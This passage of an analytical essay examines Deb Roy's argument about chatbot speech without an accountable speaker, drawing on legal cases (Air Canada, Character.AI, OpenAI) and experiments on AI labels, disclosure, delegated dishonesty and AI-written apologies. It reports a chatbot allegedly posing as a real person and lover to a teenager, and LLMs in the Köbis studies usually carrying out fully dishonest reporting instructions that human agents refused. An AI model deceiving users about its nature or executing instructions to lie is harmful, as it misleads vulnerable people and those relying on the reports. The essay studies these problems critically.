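The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive applies to death, injury, damaged property and lost data but not to purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

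Moffatt's case also shows that compensation and answering for one's words don't always go together. The employee who wrote in February 2023 did much of what Roy asks of an answerable person, by admitting that the words were wrong and offering to have them corrected, but Moffatt got no refund. A year later the tribunal ordered the refund without requiring an apology. The chatbot faced no consequences, while Air Canada faced minor ones that gave it a reason to check what its chatbot told people. A company with that kind of stake may be all a customer needs for a question about refunds, but someone who confides in a chatbot for months may want more from it.

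### Speech or product

Such a relationship was at issue in a case over Character.AI, an app on which users talk to artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with Google and two individuals, after her teenage son's suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, he began using the app shortly after he turned 14, and the complaint alleged that the program presented itself as a real person and even a lover. In the first important ruling, on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

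The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared" to accept this "at this stage". According to Futurism, she said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She allowed Garcia to sue over the app as a defective product, but only for faults in the app itself, not for ideas or expressions within it. She also accepted, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's website, that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. On that reasoning, free-speech law might protect words that have no speaker, for the sake of the people who hear them.

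Supporters of broad speech rights criticized the ruling. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar criticism in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The parties later settled, so no higher court will review the ruling. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do when they create chatbots is expressive, but that this does not make everything a chatbot produces speech.

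This dispute creates a difficulty for Roy, who wants to preserve both authorship and clear liability. If the company counts as the author of its chatbot's words, someone is responsible for them, but American law strongly protects authors from lawsuits over what their words express. If the words are only the output of a faulty product, a grieving parent can sue more easily, but the words have no author. The two aims don't always conflict, since authors can be liable for defamation or fraud. They conflict most in cases like Garcia's, where much of the alleged harm came through conversation. The European directive leaves a similar problem, because it treats software, but not information, as a product.

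In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more suits. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in part that Adam had misused the product. That argument is uncomfortable to make about a child, and it is the kind Roy has in mind when he says that responsibility spreads to users.

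A company may also be unable to pay. Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI went bankrupt in October after struggling for revenue and facing several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. Anyone with an unsettled claim against it may now have to wait alongside its other creditors. Companies meet Roy's requirement that a speaker have a future that can get worse, but people harmed by a chatbot can't count on the company still having money when their case is decided.

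### Traceability and anonymous speech

Traceability, unlike liability, would expose people who have reason to stay anonymous. If every text in public life could be traced to a named person, a tenant could be identified for complaining about a landlord, and a civil servant for warning about a minister. The US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, partly because authors may reasonably fear retaliation. Chatbots can even help such people stay anonymous by rewriting a complaint whose style their boss would recognize.

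Roy has probably considered this. The MIT Media Lab lists him as a board member of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech. He also co-wrote a 2024 study of how disguising people's voices in civic dialogue affects empathy, trust and whether they feel heard.

The two values are easier to reconcile if someone can check a speaker's identity without making it public. Newspapers do this when they quote a source whose name only the reporter and an editor know. An agency could likewise confirm that a comment came from a real resident and then publish it without the name. The resident would still be answerable, because the agency could contact them with questions. However, names can leak, and a court can order an agency to hand them over. The arrangement would also be useless to a whistleblower inside the agency.

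It seems better to let such people stay untraceable and to judge what they send on its evidence. Whether a leaked safety report is genuine doesn't depend on who posted it. But a comment consisting only of "I oppose this rule" carries weight only if a person actually opposes the rule, so officials have a much better reason to ask who is behind the comment than who is behind the leak. A label identifying the AI system that drafted a comment would expose nobody, but it also wouldn't show whether anyone held the view.

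## Readers' responses and the evidence on weakened expectations

Most of the attention the essay received came from institutions Roy leads or works for. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication featured it on its news page and in a newsletter. Roy's nonprofit, Cortico, posted a quotation from it. MIT News described it as being about how chatbots affect "language and learning development", which is not really its subject.

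The only clear independent response is KHIT Blog's *For the first time, speech has been decoupled from consequence* (2026), posted the day the essay came out. The blogger highly recommends Roy's essay but calls the idea of an agent who must answer for speech an "increasingly quaint civic notion". On this view, American society is dividing into a large group that must obey the law without being protected by it and a smaller, powerful group that is protected but rarely has to obey. Ordinary people can still lose a job or a visa over what they say. The post drew no comments, and there is no sign that Roy replied.

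The blogger's aside raises a difficulty in measuring the effect Roy describes. If powerful speakers had already stopped facing consequences for their words, people may expect less of one another for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### Parallel arguments

Roy says that exposure to empty speech lowers people's expectations, but he says little about how a chatbot's apology would make a friend's apology mean less. Bogumil Jarmulak suggests a mechanism in an essay for the Theopolis Institute, a Christian organization. The essay is a parallel argument rather than a response to Roy, whom it doesn't cite. It draws on the social philosopher Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy, who held that the most serious sentences, such as vows, are backed only by the speaker's life.

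Jarmulak applies to speech Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good when people must accept both at face value. A well-made sentence doesn't show how much effort went into it. Speakers know which of their words took little effort and will use those first. Listeners can't tell, so they will discount everything, including the words that somebody meant. But the law reverses once people can value the two kinds of money differently. If listeners can find out which messages a person stands behind, those messages should keep their value. This makes Roy's prediction easier to test, because readers who distrust all text would be a quite different result from readers who mark down text they know is AI-generated.

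The same essay shows a weakness in answerability as a remedy. A bishop can take responsibility for a letter his secretary drafted because he can read it and judge whether it is true. Chatbots let people sign things they couldn't have written and can't judge. A tenant who sends a landlord four pages of AI-drafted legal argument may be easy to find but unable to defend any of it. Roy's definition excludes this tenant, because answering means being able to explain. But a phone call that only confirmed who had sent the letter would not show whether the tenant could explain it.

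Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, made a similar case at a conference on language technology three months before Roy's essay. One of his examples is a judge who reads a beautifully written letter of remorse that may have come from a system with no experience of remorse. Srivastava proposes to measure the wider problem as "authorship entropy", meaning uncertainty about who wrote a text. For a text T and possible authors a, it is

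H(A|T) = −Σ P(a|T) log P(a|T)

where P(a|T) is the probability that a wrote T. If the reader is certain of the author, the entropy is zero. If a human and one particular model are equally likely, it is one bit (taking logarithms to base 2), and it can rise further as more models become plausible.

Entropy measures something different from accountability. A text that certainly came from a chatbot scores zero even if nobody takes responsibility for it. The retired nurse who sends officials a chatbot's draft of her views might produce a text with high entropy, yet she could defend every word. Srivastava's proposed remedy comes closer to what Roy wants. Writing software would keep a signed record that a person had edited or approved a text, and could prove this without revealing the edits. He concedes that people could simulate the editing, but thinks the record would at least make deception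 harder.

Two bloggers agree that there is no agent inside the machine but hold that people are still responsible. chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, argues that the machine's lack of agency "concentrates" responsibility, because every consequence traces back to a human decision. thelastanalogue, in *Doing Things With Words*, applies Austin to LLMs and places nearly all the ethical responsibility on users, who may commit themselves to a chatbot's words by forwarding them or letting them stand as their own. Both can be right about different cases, such as a company's decision to make its chatbot sound caring and an employee's decision to paste its answer into a report.

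Neither decision guarantees that anyone will accept the responsibility. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on chatbots as intimate advisers, describes how companies can use terms such as "clinical-grade" to gain medical authority, then use disclaimers to avoid responsibility when harm occurs. It calls the result "advisory intimacy without a subject".

### Telling people that AI wrote the words

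None of these writers tests whether listeners react as they fear. Roy relies on everyday examples, but several experiments are relevant to his claims. The simplest vary who people believe wrote a text.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The arguments shifted views by almost ten percentage points on average. More than 90% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the argument was.

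This shift in opinion could have happened in two ways. People may have weighed the arguments without trusting whoever made them, in which case the absence of a speaker did little harm. Or they may have given the AI the kind of credit that an expert earns by having a reputation to lose, as the fourth step of Roy's argument would predict.

Labels matter more when readers have little except the source to go on. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect. Many participants assumed that the AI label meant AI had written the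 whole story without help, so part of the effect probably reflected doubts about accuracy, which would shrink if AI became more reliable.

The evidence is clearer that people lose trust in someone who admits using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, report 13 experiments involving students, managers, investors and others. In one, students' trust in a professor was about 16 percent lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Disclosure reduced trust across many kinds of work, but being exposed by someone else reduced it more.

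That last result gives people a reason to conceal AI use, since those who disclose it are penalized, while those who keep quiet are penalized only if someone finds out. Roy wants to preserve authorship and traceability, and these experiments suggest that voluntary disclosure won't be enough. They also count against the idea that people have stopped caring who stands behind a piece of work. Students seem to have thought that a professor owed them some personal attention, and they rated the professor lower for withholding it.

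### Delegation and dishonesty

People who hand a task to AI may also come to feel less bound by what it says for them. The best-known evidence is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, which Köbis and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. It covers 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves and others delegated the report to a machine. Each false report was a small lie, so the task bears on speech as well as money.

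About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. That fell to about 75 percent when they had to write an explicit rule for what a machine should report, and to about half when they chose examples for it to learn from. In another version, where people set the machine a goal somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit, more than 84 percent cheated to some degree.

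The pattern suggests that people cheated more when they could avoid spelling out the lie. Someone who asks for profit can leave the details to the machine and never has to write "if the die shows one, report six," which is more or less telling the lie. This is much like Wiener's worry that people will use machines to get rid of responsibility.

The results with LLMs fit Roy's argument less neatly. When participants gave written instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently ask a machine to cheat more often than they asked a human agent to. The larger difference in these experiments was that LLMs usually carried out fully dishonest instructions, whereas most human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. Explicit prohibitions reduced the LLMs' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

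The die-roll experiments also had no listener who would remember a lie. The participants were anonymous, the sums were small, and nobody could complain a month later. An employee who lets an agent mislead a regular customer is in a very different situation. Although the studies show that delegation can make a lie easier to tell, they don't establish that regular users of AI become less honest when they speak for themselves.

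Hohenstein and Jung (2020) came closer to ordinary conversation in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*. They had people talk through a messaging app, with or without AI-suggested replies, and arranged for some of the conversations to go badly. In those conversations, participants who had the suggestions assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to their human partner. This is probably the most direct support for Roy among these experiments, because participants held their partners less responsible for the partners' own words. But the suggestions also raised people's trust in their partners, and if a suggestion led someone to send a clumsy reply, it may be fair to blame them a little less.

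### AI-written apologies and personal messages

It still matters a good deal to people whether a sympathetic message came from a person, which suggests that chatbots have not already taught them to accept words without ownership. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described something emotional in their lives and received a reply. AI generated the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to a person. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive than the others, and felt better after reading them. The advantage shrank if participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

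The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Readers can check from the text whether a problem has been understood, but caring about it depends on who is speaking. The finding therefore fits the distinction between information, where the speaker's stake may not matter much, and apologies, where it does. Similarly, Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-Mediated Apology in a Multilingual Work Context*, found that people considered a colleague's apology less authentic if AI had helped with it, which made them less willing to forgive.

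Another experiment makes it less certain that people are defending accountability. Liu, Kang and Wei (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Perceived Effort in Relationship Maintenance*, asked 208 adults to imagine a good friend called Taylor. Participants wrote to Taylor about a problem such as burnout, or about an upcoming birthday, and received a thoughtful answer. Those who learned that Taylor had help with the answer, whether from AI or from another person, felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it.

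Taylor was equally accountable in every version, since Taylor sent the message and could have answered for it. But Taylor seemed to have made more effort in some versions than in others. People may therefore penalize AI-written messages because they want their friends to make an effort, which is related to the accountability Roy defends but isn't the same. A short, careless apology that its sender is willing to answer for could fare worse than an AI-assisted one. To separate effort from accountability, researchers would have to vary the sender's effort independently of the sender's willingness to answer for the words.

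All these penalties depend on the reader knowing or suspecting that AI was involved. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) examined the more usual case, where nothing is said about AI, by asking 647 people to judge the senders of various personal and professional messages. Participants thought much worse of senders who disclosed using AI, but when AI wasn't mentioned, they judged senders about as favorably as those known to have written the message themselves. Even a reminder that the sender might have used AI did not make them suspicious enough. Yet 46 percent of the participants said they had used such tools to write messages in the previous two weeks.

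This is close to a direct test of Jarmulak's mechanism, and the result goes against it, at least for 2025. Words that took little effort to write were already in wide circulation, yet readers accepted unlabelled messages at face value and discounted only those they knew to be AI-written. Roy might say that this trust won't last, since it depends on people not thinking about how others write. Still, the decline he describes hadn't yet reached these readers, although many of them were contributing to its supposed cause.

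Suspicion may also fall only on people thought to be using AI, rather than on everyone. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. Participants who thought AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who thought people had written them all. Participants distrusted hosts they suspected of using AI only when they believed the profiles were a mixture. Public life now looks much more like the mixture. Such selective distrust could harm honest people whose prose happens to sound like a chatbot's, but that is different from a general loss of faith in what people say.

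### Change over years

Roy's claim concerns what happens "over time", but nearly all these experiments lasted a single session. They also compare one label with another, which makes a general decline hard to detect. If people came to expect half as much from every apology, they might still prefer a human apology to an AI-written one, and a researcher who measured only that preference would still find a penalty for AI and miss the decline. The penalties show that people still distinguish between the two, but not whether they expect as much of one another as they did in 2021.

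The long-term evidence about vocabulary is better. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reviews an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The researchers estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT and concluded that it had caused the increase. Another study found a similar shift in about 22 million words of unscripted podcast talk. People also tend to match the vocabulary of a conversation partner, and more strongly if they believe the partner is a computer.

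So chatbots can change how people talk to one another within a few years, even when no chatbot is present. This makes Roy's fifth step more plausible. But a speaker can pick up "delve" without noticing or losing anything, while someone who stops expecting friends to keep their promises loses something valuable, and each kept promise gives them a reason to go on expecting it.

A better test would ask the same people every year how much weight they give to a friend's apology or a colleague's promise, and whether they would complain if the promise were broken. Comparing heavy chatbot users with light ones wouldn't be enough, because people who already expect little of their friends may turn to chatbots more. Researchers could instead give some volunteers a reason to use a chatbot less for several months and see whether their expectations of other people recovered. Even then, they would be looking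 for a small change in expectations that politics, social media and ordinary disappointments also affect.
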